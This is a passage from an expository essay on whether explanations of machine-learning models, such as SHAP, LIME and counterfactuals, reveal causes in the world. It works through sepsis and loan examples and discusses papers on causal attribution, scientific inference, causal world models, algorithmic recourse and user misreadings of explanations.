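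It works in three steps. An algorithm named PC, after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link whenever two variables are independent once one controls for some of the others. A second algorithm estimates the total causal effect $W_i$ of each feature on the real target. The method then computes a causal Shapley value, multiplies each feature's contribution by its share of the total effects,

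$$\gamma_i = \frac{|W_i|}{\sum_j |W_j|},$$

and rescales the results so that they sum to the prediction.

Because the weight $\gamma_i$ concerns the outcome and multiplies a quantity that concerns the model, a feature with no causal path to the target always scores zero, even if the model relies on it. In one of the paper's simulations, smoking and stress cause both lung cancer and coffee drinking, and coffee has no effect on cancer. Causal SHAP gave coffee 0, while the standard version, which assumes independent features, gave it 1.82. The standard version gives zero to features the model ignores, so the model had almost certainly used coffee in its predictions. Causal SHAP's zero correctly describes coffee's effect on cancer but not the model's use of coffee, so an engineer relying on that score to find misplaced reliance on coffee would miss it.

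The combination can fail altogether, as it does in the sepsis example. With the true graph, neither pulse nor blood pressure has a path to the outcome, so every $W_i$ is zero and the formula for the weights divides zero by zero. The scores must add up to the prediction of 2, so they cannot also match the features' real effects, which are all 0.

The tests provide limited evidence that Causal SHAP explains the world. In the lung cancer simulation, it gave smoking an average score of 5.35, close to the reference value of 5.22, while Shapley Flow gave 2.16 and the asymmetric version 5.94. In the heart disease simulation, Causal SHAP had the smallest overall error but still scored diet at 0.24, against a reference value of 0.55. These reference values are themselves SHAP scores, from a model that uses only features that influence the target and are not influenced by other features. Both simulations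 also had no hidden variables, as the method assumes.

The correct graph is unknown for the two real medical datasets, one on irritable bowel syndrome and one on colorectal cancer, so the paper instead added features to a random forest in order of their scores and measured how well it predicted. Causal SHAP had an AUROC of 0.859 on the first and 0.627 on the second. The best competing methods had 0.859 and 0.626, and results varied by about 0.02 between runs, so the differences mean little. The test also rewards features that help prediction, as the insulin prescription would have done.

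### Is every explanation a claim about causes?

Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, argues more generally that there is a ground truth for the correct explanation, the causal model of the system in question, and that the field has mostly neglected to look for it. Researchers often say that explanation methods conflict because no such ground truth exists. Karimi sorts requests for explanation into six questions. Two are about what generates the data, two about how a model turns inputs into outputs, and two about why the model made a particular decision and what would have changed it.

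He supports this with two theorems. The sufficiency theorem states that anyone with full access to the true structural causal model can answer all six questions accurately and completely. The necessity theorem states that anyone relying on a causal model that differs from the true one in any equation, or in its noise distribution, must get at least one of the six wrong.

Both theorems depend heavily on Karimi's definitions and assumptions. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches what the true causal model predicts, so the true model gives accurate answers by definition. The necessity theorem assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions. Given the definition, the theorem does little more than restate this assumption.

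The assumption also excludes some harmless differences. Rewriting the sepsis equation $Y = 2L + U_Y$ as $Y = 2L + 2U'$, where $U' = U_Y/2$, changes the equation and the noise distribution but doesn't change any prediction about observations, interventions or counterfactuals.

Karimi denies that the theorems are a tautology and compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible predictor, which researchers use as a target even though they can rarely compute it. The comparison is a fair defence of defining an ideal for the field to aim for, but such a definition cannot show that people who ask for an explanation were asking for that ideal all along.

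A more serious problem is that the theorems refer to one causal model when there are two. Karimi distinguishes the predictive model from the causal model of the world, and assigns questions about internal workings to "the model's SCM". Yet according to the sufficiency theorem, the causal model of the data-generating process is enough to answer all six questions. Someone who knew everything about how sepsis develops could not tell from that whether the hospital had installed $2P$ or $2B$. The theorem holds only if "the true model" covers both the physiology and the software, with the learned function as one of its equations.

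Someone who asks only about the software doesn't need to know the physiology either. In his proof of necessity, Karimi argues that one cannot say how a model transforms its inputs without causal knowledge, because a hidden variable might influence both the inputs and the output. Zhao's observation answers this for any model that people can run, because they can set the inputs themselves, so nothing confounds the result. The knowledge they gain is causal, as Karimi would insist, but it is about the program. An engineer can learn exactly how $2P$ responds to the pulse and still know nothing about sepsis.

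Karimi's argument is much stronger when a reader wants to act on the world or expects conditions to change. He points out that when an environment shifts, usually only one causal mechanism changes. For instance, on the ward where a drug holds every patient's pulse at the average, an explanation based on circulatory failure still applies, but one based on pulse does not. He also accepts that explanations based on correlation may be enough for finding patterns, biases or anomalies, and that the causal knowledge required depends on what the reader wants to do. This claim is more modest than the one in his title, and easier to defend.

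### How much can one do with an uncertain graph?

Karimi acknowledges that his ideal replaces one hard problem with another. Causal discovery, or inferring a graph from data, usually assumes no hidden common causes. It needs large samples, and the size required grows quickly with the number of variables. Even with unlimited data, it often returns a class of graphs that all imply the same pattern of independence.

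In the sepsis records, pulse, blood pressure and outcome are all correlated, and each pair stays correlated after controlling for the third. The PC algorithm would therefore keep all three links but could not determine their directions. Because it assumes there are no hidden variables, it would also wrongly treat each link as a direct causal relationship. Sani and colleagues use a related algorithm, FCI, which allows for hidden common causes. Given the same records, FCI would also keep the three links but mark the ends of each as undetermined, which is correct but doesn't help a doctor choose a treatment.

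An analyst cannot always tell from correlations that the causal graph matters. Zhao describes a model that returns $X_2$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. If the two are causally unrelated, changing $X_1$ never affects the output. But $X_2$ might instead be the product of $X_1$ and a hidden random sign. The data would look the same, yet changing $X_1$ would reverse the output every time. Causal Shapley values do not distinguish the two cases either, because half the reversals raise the output and half lower it. The average effect is therefore zero, and $X_1$ scores zero under both graphs.

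Partial causal knowledge still helps. Heskes and colleagues need only a partial causal order, plus a judgement about whether features of equal rank share a hidden cause or influence one another. (Only the ideal version of their method requires the complete graph, although *Causal SHAP* states that the method itself does.) In the bicycle example, knowing that the seasons drive the weather was enough.

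When several graphs remain plausible, an analyst can compute the scores under each and report the range, as with equally good models. For the model $2P$ and the patient with $P = B = 1$, the score for blood pressure ranges from 0 to 0.9 and the score for pulse from 1.1 to 2, so pulse contributes more to this model's prediction under all three graphs. *Causal SHAP* leaves combining several possible graphs to future work.

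A range of this kind describes the prediction, but uncertainty about the graph weakens claims about the outcome more. The sepsis records are consistent with circulatory failure driving pulse, blood pressure and the outcome, with blood pressure itself having no effect on the outcome. They are equally consistent with pulse and blood pressure each harming the patient directly, with effects of about 1. Both causal structures give the same joint distribution of the three recorded variables, so to tell them apart the hospital would have to change some patients' blood pressure and observe what happened.

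## What can be learned about the world by explaining a model?

A hospital could test whether low blood pressure harms patients by changing it in some of them, but it would need a reason to run that trial before hundreds of others. An explanation of a model might provide that reason. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about how much more can be learned from an explanation, and whether it can ever justify a claim about the disease without the trial.

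In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Sullivan argues that a model's complexity is not the main obstacle to learning about the world from it. She starts with a very simple model, Thomas Schelling's simulation of racial segregation, which he designed to run with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. The two kinds represent people of different races. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, even though every coin would have stayed put if 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind.

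The simulation gives what philosophers call a how-possibly explanation: mild preferences could segregate a city. A how-actually explanation also needs evidence that such preferences drive real people's moves, and nobody had that evidence when Schelling introduced the model. Institutional racism might have caused all the segregation. Studies many years later gave limited support to preferences as a cause. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty, and her argument has two premises:

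1. A model explains a real phenomenon only if evidence connects the causes or dependencies in the model to those in the phenomenon.
2. Scientists can obtain that evidence without knowing every detail of how the model works.

She concludes that link uncertainty prevents understanding, but opacity by itself does not. To support the second premise, she points out that we learn the same thing from Schelling's model whether we run it on a checkerboard or on a computer, in any programming language.

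The second premise is easier to accept for Schelling's model than for a neural network. Everyone knows the rule that moves the coins, and only its implementation varies, whereas researchers often do not know the rule a network follows. Sullivan later specified that the higher-level features a model relies on matter, not its inner details. Explanation methods are therefore still useful, because researchers cannot look for evidence about a feature until they know that the model relies on it.

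Her account also raises the question of what the model adds once the evidence has been gathered. Schelling's model still adds something, because a survey of preferences would not show that such mild preferences are enough to segregate a whole board. The sepsis model $2P$ adds much less, because if a trial showed that slowing the pulse helped patients, the trial would already have measured the effect.

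In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan compares machine-learning models to highly idealised toy models, which can be useful without resembling their targets. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, takes up this analogy and discusses machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without deriving them from a mechanism. The second description fits $2P$ better, because Schelling built a possible mechanism into his toy model, while $2P$ contains only a weight, for which somebody has to propose a mechanism.

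### Explanations as simplified models

A separate objection from critics of post-hoc explanation is that the explanation may not accurately describe the model. LIME's small linear model uses a different formula from the network it explains and sometimes makes different predictions. The critics conclude that it rationalises the network's output instead of explaining it.

The philosopher Will Fleisher replies that the same reasoning would disqualify much of science. Physicists understand a falling stone by falsely assuming that there is no air resistance. He argues that false simplifications can also help people understand a network, so a mismatch alone is not a sufficient reason to reject an explanation. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) makes a similar argument, on the condition that users remain aware of where the explanation departs from the truth.

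The fluid example shows why that condition matters so much. The predicted improvement was $1 - (x-1)^2$ for $x$ litres, and the straight line that best matches it at half a litre is $0.75 + (x - 0.5)$. At 0.6 litres, the line gives 0.85 and the model gives 0.84. At 1.5 litres, the line gives 1.75 and the model gives 0.75. The line is a helpful simplification for someone who knows that it applies only near half a litre, but it is dangerous for anyone who doesn't know this.

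Physicists usually know which forces they have ignored and can estimate how much those forces matter. People who use LIME often have no such estimate, although its linear models can fail to reproduce even the decision they are meant to explain. The comparison with science therefore answers a general objection to post-hoc methods, but someone still has to check each explanation against the model. The comparison also doesn't show that an explanation of the model is true of the world, since even an exact account of $2P$ describes only $2P$.

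### Can an accurate model and a faithful explanation be enough?

Suppose the explanation is faithful and the model predicts well. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that the two together still do not justify a claim about how the phenomenon works. They borrow Fleisher's description of an explanation as a model of a model. Their argument runs as follows:

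1. Scientists establish that a model is reliable by comparing its predictions with real outcomes.
2. They establish that an explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model.
3. Neither comparison checks whether the model reaches its outputs in the way that the phenomenon produces its outcomes.
4. A claim about the phenomenon's structure, meaning its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation, requires that check.

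Better models and better explanations therefore cannot close the gap. Oh and Jin illustrate this with chest X-rays. Suppose that sick patients lie in a different position from healthy ones in every hospital that researchers can test. A model that detects the position and a model that detects the disease then make identical predictions, so they are equally accurate. Adding another hospital either breaks the correlation, which reveals that the first model relies on position, or leaves the two models equally accurate. A sick patient in a healthy patient's position would distinguish the models, but by assumption no such patient turns up, so someone has to create the case deliberately.

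A faithful explanation would show which model relies on position, and any radiologist would know that position is not a disease. The explanation does not include that second premise, but it is such common medical knowledge that one might not notice it is missing. For pulse and blood pressure in sepsis, common medical knowledge does not settle the question, so the missing premise has to be established by research.

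Their most demanding case is a model that agrees with the phenomenon on every input. In the hospital where a fast pulse itself harms patients, two small networks both output $2P$, but only one uses blood pressure internally. Both are as accurate as any model could be there. A faithful account of the internal steps of the network that uses blood pressure would give blood pressure a role it does not have in these patients. A researcher who explained the other network would get a truer picture, but only by luck, since the two networks are equally accurate and the two explanations equally faithful.

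This case is convincing about internal steps but less so about which inputs matter, because that depends on what "every input" includes. If the hospital had also checked the predictions after drugs had changed patients' pulse and blood pressure, agreement would have been evidence about causes. Oh and Jin count interventions on the phenomenon as evidence from outside the chain of model and explanation. That is consistent, but it limits their conclusion to reliability as researchers usually measure it, on outcomes they observe without intervening.

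They also consider a researcher who restricts the learning algorithm to models with the right causal structure. They accept that a faithful explanation would then describe the phenomenon, but point out that the researcher assumed that structure. The constraint also specifies only the parts and their connections, not how each part works. Such a model can still teach something new. In the sepsis example, a researcher who can measure circulatory failure and assumes that it causes bad outcomes still needs data to learn that its effect is 2.

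Oh and Jin accept explanations as sources of how-possibly claims if prior theory, evidence from better-understood systems or a possible test gives the claim some standing. They reject explanations as grounds for how-actually claims.

Oh's earlier defence is largely compatible with this in practice. It describes "mediated understanding", in which an explanation suggests a hypothesis, experts judge it against what they know, and researchers test it. Both papers require evidence from outside the model, but they differ on what the explanation contributes. The 2024 paper calls post-hoc explanations "our primary epistemic window" into complex phenomena, while the 2026 paper says that a scientist who treats an explanation as a window onto the phenomenon has mistaken a description of the model for a justified claim about the world.

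The earlier paper's other principle, "bounded factivity", allows an explanation to be only approximately true within stated limits. It is a reply to critics who complain that explanations do not match the model exactly. The later argument would still apply if the match were exact.

### Starting with a question about the data

Oh and Jin limit their argument to structure and exclude regularities that only help with prediction. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues study those regularities in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022). For these regularities, an accurate model does provide evidence about the world.

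In a traditional scientific model, each part stands for something, such as the mass of a planet in Newton's theory of gravity. The parts of a neural network generally do not. One unit in an image network responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore treat the whole model as an approximation of an ideal predictor, the model with the lowest possible expected error. For squared error, the ideal predictor is the average outcome given all the features:

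$$m(x) = E[Y \mid X = x].$$

Their procedure has five steps:

1. State the scientific question as a property of the distribution that the data came from.
2. Check that the ideal predictor would answer it, given enough knowledge of how the features are distributed.
3. Choose a descriptor, a calculation that gives the right answer for the ideal predictor and nearly the right answer for any model close to it.
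4. Estimate the descriptor for the trained model from the available data.
5. Quantify the uncertainty.

Their example is a fictional researcher, Laura, who wants to know how students' grades in mathematics relate to their grades in Portuguese. She has real data on students in Portuguese schools, and a neural network that predicts the mathematics grade from all the recorded attributes. Her question is about $E[Y \mid X_p]$, where $X_p$ is the Portuguese grade. The ideal predictor answers it if she averages its predictions over students with the same Portuguese grade:

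$$E[Y \mid X_p] = E[m(X) \mid X_p].$$

The resulting curve is a conditional partial dependence plot, which, unlike an ordinary partial dependence plot, accounts for how likely a Portuguese grade is given a student's other attributes. Laura's curve shows a strong relationship only for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 on a scale from 0 to 20. Few students scored outside that range, so she cannot tell whether the relationship really weakens there.

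Choosing a descriptor that fits the question removes much of the conflict between equally good models. The table shows the slopes of both kinds of plot for blood pressure in the original sepsis example.

| Model | Conditional plot | Ordinary plot |
|---|---|---|
| $2P$ | 1.80 | 0 |
| $P + B$ | 1.90 | 1 |
| $2B$ | 2.00 | 2 |
| Ideal predictor | 1.90 | 1.00 |

The three models disagree completely about the ordinary plot and hardly at all about the conditional one. A short inequality explains why. Let $\hat m$ be the trained model and $g$ the calculation that turns a model into its conditional plot. Then

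$$E\big[(g(\hat m) - g(m))^2\big] \le E\big[(\hat m(X) - m(X))^2\big].$$

The right-hand side is the amount by which the model's mean squared error exceeds the ideal predictor's. For $2P$ that excess is 0.20, so the root-mean-square error of its conditional plot is at most 0.45, and is actually 0.10. The ordinary plot has an error of 1. It has no such bound because it depends on combinations of pulse and blood pressure that are rare in real patients and so hardly affect the model's accuracy.

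### Three ways for the answer to be wrong

Two kinds of error separate Laura's curve from the true one. Model error is the difference between the descriptor's value for the trained model and its value for the ideal predictor. It includes any systematic bias in the learning algorithm and the variance from refitting the model to different samples. Estimation error arises because she calculates the descriptor from a limited number of students. Christoph Molnar and co-authors defined true values and confidence intervals for partial dependence plots and permutation importance in 2021, and Freiesleben and colleagues extend the idea to other explanation methods.

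Suppose a hospital fits a linear regression to 100 sepsis patients and draws the ordinary partial dependence plot for blood pressure. Refitting variance gives the slope of the plot a standard deviation of about 0.25 across training samples. If the hospital instead keeps a single model, $P + B$, and calculates the plot from different groups of 100 patients, the slope is always 1. The height of the line still varies with each group's average pulse, and this estimation error has a standard deviation of 0.1.

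If the hospital's model is $2P$, the slope is 0 in every group of patients. A confidence interval that allowed only for estimation error would have zero width and exclude the ideal predictor's slope of 1. Refitting would reveal the problem if the new models gave blood pressure some weight. But an algorithm that always dropped blood pressure would produce a slope of 0 every time, and this consistency would make the result look trustworthy.

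Permutation importance can go wrong in the same ways. Shuffling the pulse adds 7.6 to the squared error of $2P$, compared with 2.0 for the ideal predictor. Repeating the shuffle many times gives a more precise estimate of the 7.6 but doesn't bring it closer to 2.0.

Freiesleben and colleagues give an interval that accounts for both model error and estimation error, but it assumes that the learning algorithm finds the ideal predictor on average over training samples. They call this assumption strong and untestable. In Laura's case, most of the uncertainty came from model error, so an interval based on her single network would have been much too narrow.

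The third step, choosing the descriptor, also needs care. One suggested descriptor for how much worse one could predict the outcome without a feature is conditional permutation importance, which shuffles the feature only among similar cases. In the sepsis example, the right answer for the pulse is 0.19, but shuffling the pulse among patients with the same blood pressure raises the error of $P + B$ by 0.38, because it adds noise from another patient's pulse as well as removing information. For an ideal predictor under squared error, the result is always exactly twice the right answer, so halving it corrects it.

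Laura could also have skipped the network and averaged the mathematics grades of students with each Portuguese grade. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend explaining a model mainly when features are easy to collect and outcomes are not, and they advise against it when a more direct calculation is more reliable. Suppose a hospital knows the outcome for only 100 patients but has the pulse and blood pressure of many thousands. Estimating the association between blood pressure and outcome directly from the 100 gives a slope with a standard deviation of 0.118. Using a two-feature model and the larger set of readings reduces the standard deviation to 0.110. This gain is small, but the effort might be more worthwhile for a more complicated relationship.

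The answer is still an association, and Freiesleben and colleagues tell scientists with causal questions to use causal models.

### When would a model's picture be causal?

Explaining a model can show what causes an outcome in the world if the model's features are causally independent of one another and all cause the outcome, or if a partial dependence plot meets the back-door criterion. Some algorithms also train on data from several environments, including some in which researchers have intervened, and look for predictors that stay accurate in all of them. All of these cases require knowledge or data about interventions.

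*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a system that performs well under enough interventions must have learned the causes. The theorem applies to agents, which observe some variables and make a decision to maximise a utility. A classifier counts as an agent because its prediction is a decision and its utility is high when its loss is low. The environment is a causal graph with probabilities attached, and it includes all common causes, even those the agent cannot observe.

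The agent then faces changes to this environment that the theorem calls local interventions. Each one alters a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing it at one value or adding a constant to it. Mixtures apply different interventions with chosen probabilities. If $\Sigma$ is the set of all such mixtures and $\pi^*_\sigma$ is the agent's best policy under the mixture $\sigma$, then for almost all decision tasks

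$$\{\pi^*_\sigma\}_{\sigma \in \Sigma} \;\text{ determines }\; (G, P),$$

where $G$ is the causal graph and $P$ the joint distribution of all the variables that influence the utility.

A simulated ward illustrates the idea behind the proof. An alarm earns 1 point if it sounds for a patient who deteriorates, loses 1 if it sounds for a patient who does not, and earns nothing if it stays silent. It should therefore sound when the risk is above 50%. Hide all readings from the alarm, impose low blood pressure on a share $q$ of patients, and make the rest deteriorate. If low pressure leads to deterioration with probability $r$, the overall risk is

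$$q\,r + (1 - q).$$

As $q$ increases, the risk falls, and a perfect alarm stops sounding when the risk reaches 50%. If that happens at $q = 0.625$, then $r$ must be 20%. Suppose the procedure is repeated with normal blood pressure. If the alarm again stops at 0.625, blood pressure makes no difference. If it stops at about 0.556, the risk under normal pressure is 10%, so low pressure doubles the risk. An observer can therefore work out a causal effect using only the values of $q$ at which the decision changes.

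A second theorem does not require perfect decisions. If the agent's expected utility is never more than $\delta$ below the best possible, an observer can recover an approximate causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. The observer may miss weak causal links. A third theorem shows the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can make nearly optimal decisions after these interventions.

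The main result requires that the agent's decision not affect any of the variables through which the environment influences the agent's utility, and that the best policy depend on how the environment's variables are distributed. Richens and Everitt also assume that the variables take finitely many values and that the observer knows the utility function. "Almost all" excludes finely tuned tasks, such as those where a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

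An ordinary predictor trained on one dataset does not meet the theorem's main condition, success across a large set of interventions. The sepsis model $2P$, for example, fails on the ward where a drug holds the pulse at its average. Richens and Everitt note that the joint distribution of features and labels does not in general reveal which causes the other. A real sepsis alarm also violates the theorem's first assumption if doctors treat patients because of it, since its decision then affects the outcome.

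The theorem qualifies Oh and Jin's argument, because it shows that a sufficiently demanding kind of reliability does depend on the phenomenon's causal structure. But it offers little practical help with an opaque model. To verify that a model is reliable under so many interventions, researchers would have to carry out many of them, and the results would already reveal many of the causes. The theorem also does not imply that a SHAP or LIME score would display the causal model, because the observer recovers that model from changes in the agent's decisions, not from attributions for a single environment.

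### From an attribution to an experiment

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, say of SHAP that altering a model's inputs does not generally establish causes, but can sometimes identify possible causal factors for researchers to confirm empirically. To trust an explanation, they also require that a single method give consistent explanations in relevantly similar cases and that different methods agree. They require both because several methods can agree on a wrong explanation. Both conditions help to establish what the model does, but explanations of $2P$ could satisfy them while crediting a pulse that has no effect on the patient.

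Oh and Jin describe a case in which researchers did the experiments. In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources. Saliency maps highlighted some regions where no disease could be, including the edges of the image and the laterality markers, which label the left or right side of the body. This suggested the hypothesis that the networks were using the markers to make the diagnosis.

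The researchers tested it by swapping markers between positive and negative images. This changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, a comparison that matters because any edit might disturb a network. The swap established that the markers affected the networks' output, which the maps alone had not.

Neither the attribution nor the swap explained why the markers were useful. To explain that, the researchers needed to know that the positive and negative images came from different sources, so that differences between sources coincided with differences in diagnosis. If this explanation was right, the networks would fail on images from elsewhere, and at new hospitals they lost about half their performance. The attribution had shown the researchers where to look, the swap had confirmed what the networks responded to, and the results at new hospitals had shown that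 the association did not hold in general. The researchers learned about the networks and how the images had been collected, but nothing new about the disease.

In Oh's main example, Lukas Klein and colleagues trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in stained sections of human pancreas, then used several explanation methods to see which tissue the networks relied on. The explanations highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that release insulin and other hormones. They then measured the distance from islets to fat cells directly. It was significantly shorter in people with diabetes, after adjustment for age, sex, body mass index, and differences between patient cohorts and staining methods.

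The measurement is a finding about patients, and it would stand even if someone deleted the networks. The networks and their explanations were valuable because they pointed to that distance among the thousands of things one could measure in a section. Measuring it in new patients would be a stronger test than measuring it in the same tissue, because a pattern tends to look stronger in the sections where it was first noticed.

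Klein and colleagues suggest that fat cells release substances that impair the islets. The distances are consistent with this, but they would also fit if diabetes changed the tissue, or if some aspect of body fat that body mass index misses affected both the tissue and the disease. Oh considers the findings genuine contributions to understanding how the disease develops. They do contribute evidence of an association, but for the proposed mechanism they provide a how-possibly explanation with some statistical support.

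Oh also reports that the best network relied more on two other types of islet cell and on nerve tissue than on beta cells, which produce insulin. He takes this to challenge the usual focus on beta cells. That inference is weaker, because a tissue can predict diabetes well just because its changes are easy to see under a microscope.

To test the proposed mechanism directly, researchers could grow islets from the same donor with and without fat cells nearby and compare how much insulin they release. If the islets next to fat cells released less, the difference could not be due to the donor's diabetes or body fat, since both groups came from the same person. The result would support a causal claim, at least for islets in a dish, that neither the network nor the measured distances could justify.

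## What happens when people act on an explanation?

A scientist can test a hypothesis before relying on it, but a refused loan applicant or a doctor responding to a sepsis alert usually has to act on an explanation without testing it. They may want to change the model's output, the real outcome, or both, and an explanation that helps them change one can be a poor guide to changing the other. For example, slowing the pulse of a patient scored by the sepsis model $2P$ would stop the alarm without helping the patient.

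### Advice on how to get a different decision

Algorithmic recourse is advice on what a person could change to reverse a model's unfavourable decision. Early methods took the advice from counterfactual explanations, the smallest changes to a person's features $x^F$ that would reverse the decision of a model $h$:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \ \text{dist}(x, x^F) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x) \neq h(x^F).$$

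Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera object in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) that a counterfactual explanation shows people where they need to get to, but not how to get there. In their example, a lender approves a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times the bank balance reaches 225,000 dollars. An applicant with a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000 scores 200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of 100,000 or a balance of 30,000.

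But people with higher salaries also save more. Suppose the balance is 30% of the salary plus a personal amount $U$. One can then work out the effect of a raise in three steps:

1. Infer the personal amount from the applicant's present situation: $U = 25{,}000 - 0.3 \times 75{,}000 = 2{,}500$.
2. Set the salary to its new value, say 85,000.
3. Recompute the balance, $0.3 \times 85{,}000 + 2{,}500 = 28{,}000$, and the score, $85{,}000 + 5 \times 28{,}000 = 225{,}000$.

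A raise of 10,000 dollars is therefore enough, although the counterfactual specified 25,000. Ignoring causal links can also produce advice that fails. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who move a rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield, but the lower temperature there may cancel the gain.

They therefore search for the cheapest set of actions $A$ instead of the nearest set of features:

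$$A^* = \arg\min_A \ \text{cost}(A; x^F) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h\big(x^{A}\big) \neq h(x^F),$$

where $x^A$ is the person's features after the actions and all their consequences. This requires a causal model of the features, with the difficulties that other graph-based methods have. It also still aims at the model's decision. Whether the applicant would repay the loan does not appear in the formula.

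### A better score or a better borrower

Suppose a lender estimates an applicant's risk of default, in per cent, as

$$\text{risk} = 0.2 \times \text{card use} + 0.4 \times \text{debt payments}.$$

Card use is the percentage of the credit card limit that the applicant has used, and debt payments are a percentage of income. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 15%. In this example, high debt payments cause defaults. High card use helps the lender predict defaults without causing them, because people who are short of cash tend both to run up their cards and to default. Debt payments are unrelated to these cash shortages.

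An applicant with card use of 60% and payments of 20% has an estimated risk of 20%, and the lender refuses the loan. Two actions would reverse that decision.

| Action | Card use | Debt payments | Estimated risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Open a second card with the same limit and leave it unused | 30% | 20% | 14% | 20% |
| Pay off a car loan | 60% | 5% | 14% | 14% |

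Opening a card doubles the applicant's credit limit and so halves the share of it in use, but the applicant owes and earns as much as before. If 1,000 such applicants open a card, the lender expects 140 of them to default, but 200 do.

A feature attribution would steer applicants towards the card. If the average applicant has card use of 30% and payments of 15%, the interventional Shapley values are +6 points for card use and +2 for payments. These values correctly describe the lender's calculation, and an applicant who wants only the loan could use them to get it.

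*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) calls the first kind of success acceptance and the second improvement. Acceptance means that the model's decision changes, and improvement means that the real outcome it predicts changes. In the paper's example, a hospital screens visitors for COVID-19 by their symptoms. Cough drops could get an infected visitor past the screening, while a vaccination would lower the risk of infection. The paper's method recommends only actions on causes of the real outcome, so in the loan example it would ignore the second card.

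They compared it with counterfactual explanations and with Karimi's causal method on four simulated or partly simulated datasets in which they knew the true causes. In the three datasets that allowed people to game the model, both older methods produced almost no improvement. One dataset concerned programmers who wanted a job. The older methods' advice was to add activity to their profiles on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the new method's advice was to get a degree or gain experience. Following the new method's advice takes far more effort, which is a drawback for someone who needs the job now.

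The easier advice was also less likely to work after the model changed. When König and colleagues trained other models of similar accuracy on the same data, those models usually rejected people who had followed the easier advice, but they accepted nearly as many of the people who had improved as the original model did. An applicant may take months to act, and the lender may have retrained its model by then.

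Improvement does not guarantee acceptance, however. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that an action leads to a good outcome, and suppose the lender accepts people whose predicted probability of a good outcome exceeds $t$. König and colleagues prove that, for a suitably accurate predictor, the probability of acceptance is at least

$$\frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $t = 0.5$, the guaranteed probability of acceptance is 90%. The lender in the example requires a repayment probability of 85%, so $t = 0.85$, and the same guarantee then requires $\gamma = 0.985$. The guarantee is therefore weak for strict lenders. When only the causal graph is available, the guarantee also assumes that no unrecorded cause affects both the features and the outcome. Cash shortages are such a cause, and paying off the car loan works as predicted only because payments are unrelated to these shortages.

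Gaming can hurt people who take no part in it. Suppose half of the applicants with card use of 30% and payments of 20% reached those figures by opening a card, and the other half had always used their cards lightly. The first half default at a rate of 20% and the second at 14%, so the overall rate is 17%. A model retrained on these records would predict a default rate above the 15% limit for the whole group, and the lender would start refusing the light users too.

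*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) analyses this cycle of advice, response and retraining. It looks for a stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged after people have responded to it, and proves that repeated retraining approaches such a model if people's responses are weak enough. In experiments on credit data, models that took causal links into account gave people less reason to manipulate features that do not affect repayment. But the analysis leaves out the unfairness to light users. It assumes that the best action depends on the model and on costs that are the same for everyone, so all applicants make the same change. A lender could correct for this uniform change by moving the threshold.

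### Do readers take attributions for causes?

People often read more into an attribution than it contains. In the user study for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations, some participants assumed that the attributions were causal. One, thinking about how to improve her health, said that "you could target the biggest factors". In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants inferred which way to change a feature from the sign and size of its contribution. This inference can be wrong even about the model, as with the patient whose 1.5 litres of fluid had a positive score although more fluid would have lowered the prediction. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants saw a chart that showed only a feature's importance and inferred from it whether the feature had raised or lowered a prediction.

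Specialists make similar mistakes. Sarpong and Commey list claims from published applied papers, including that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's Shapley value, and that a feature with a higher score matters more for the underlying phenomenon.

These observations show that people misread explanations, but measuring how much the explanation itself contributes requires a comparison group. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, ran two randomised experiments with a total of 364 people recruited online. Participants advised a fictional friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group considered nine factors without hearing of any AI system. A second group was also told that an AI system used these factors and had predicted a salary below £30,000. A third group was told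 all of this and also received a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with each attribute to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to try to earn more. The explanations significantly raised the recommendations in both experiments, but had no significant effect on the expectations compared with hearing the prediction alone. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the explanations changed beliefs about causes rather than beliefs about what predicts salary.

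The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. With 30 to 46 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a small change in expectations. The effect on recommendations was fairly small in the first experiment, and it did not appear for education and employment sector, which participants already believed to affect pay. The explanations were also unusually strong, since each presented a single change, however trivial, as enough to reverse the prediction.

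In the second experiment, some participants also read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations describe those correlations, not what causes a higher salary. The note lowered the recommendations of people who saw explanations to about the level of those who saw only the prediction. Adding such a warning costs a software company almost nothing, but nobody knows how well it works on tired users who have already seen it many times.

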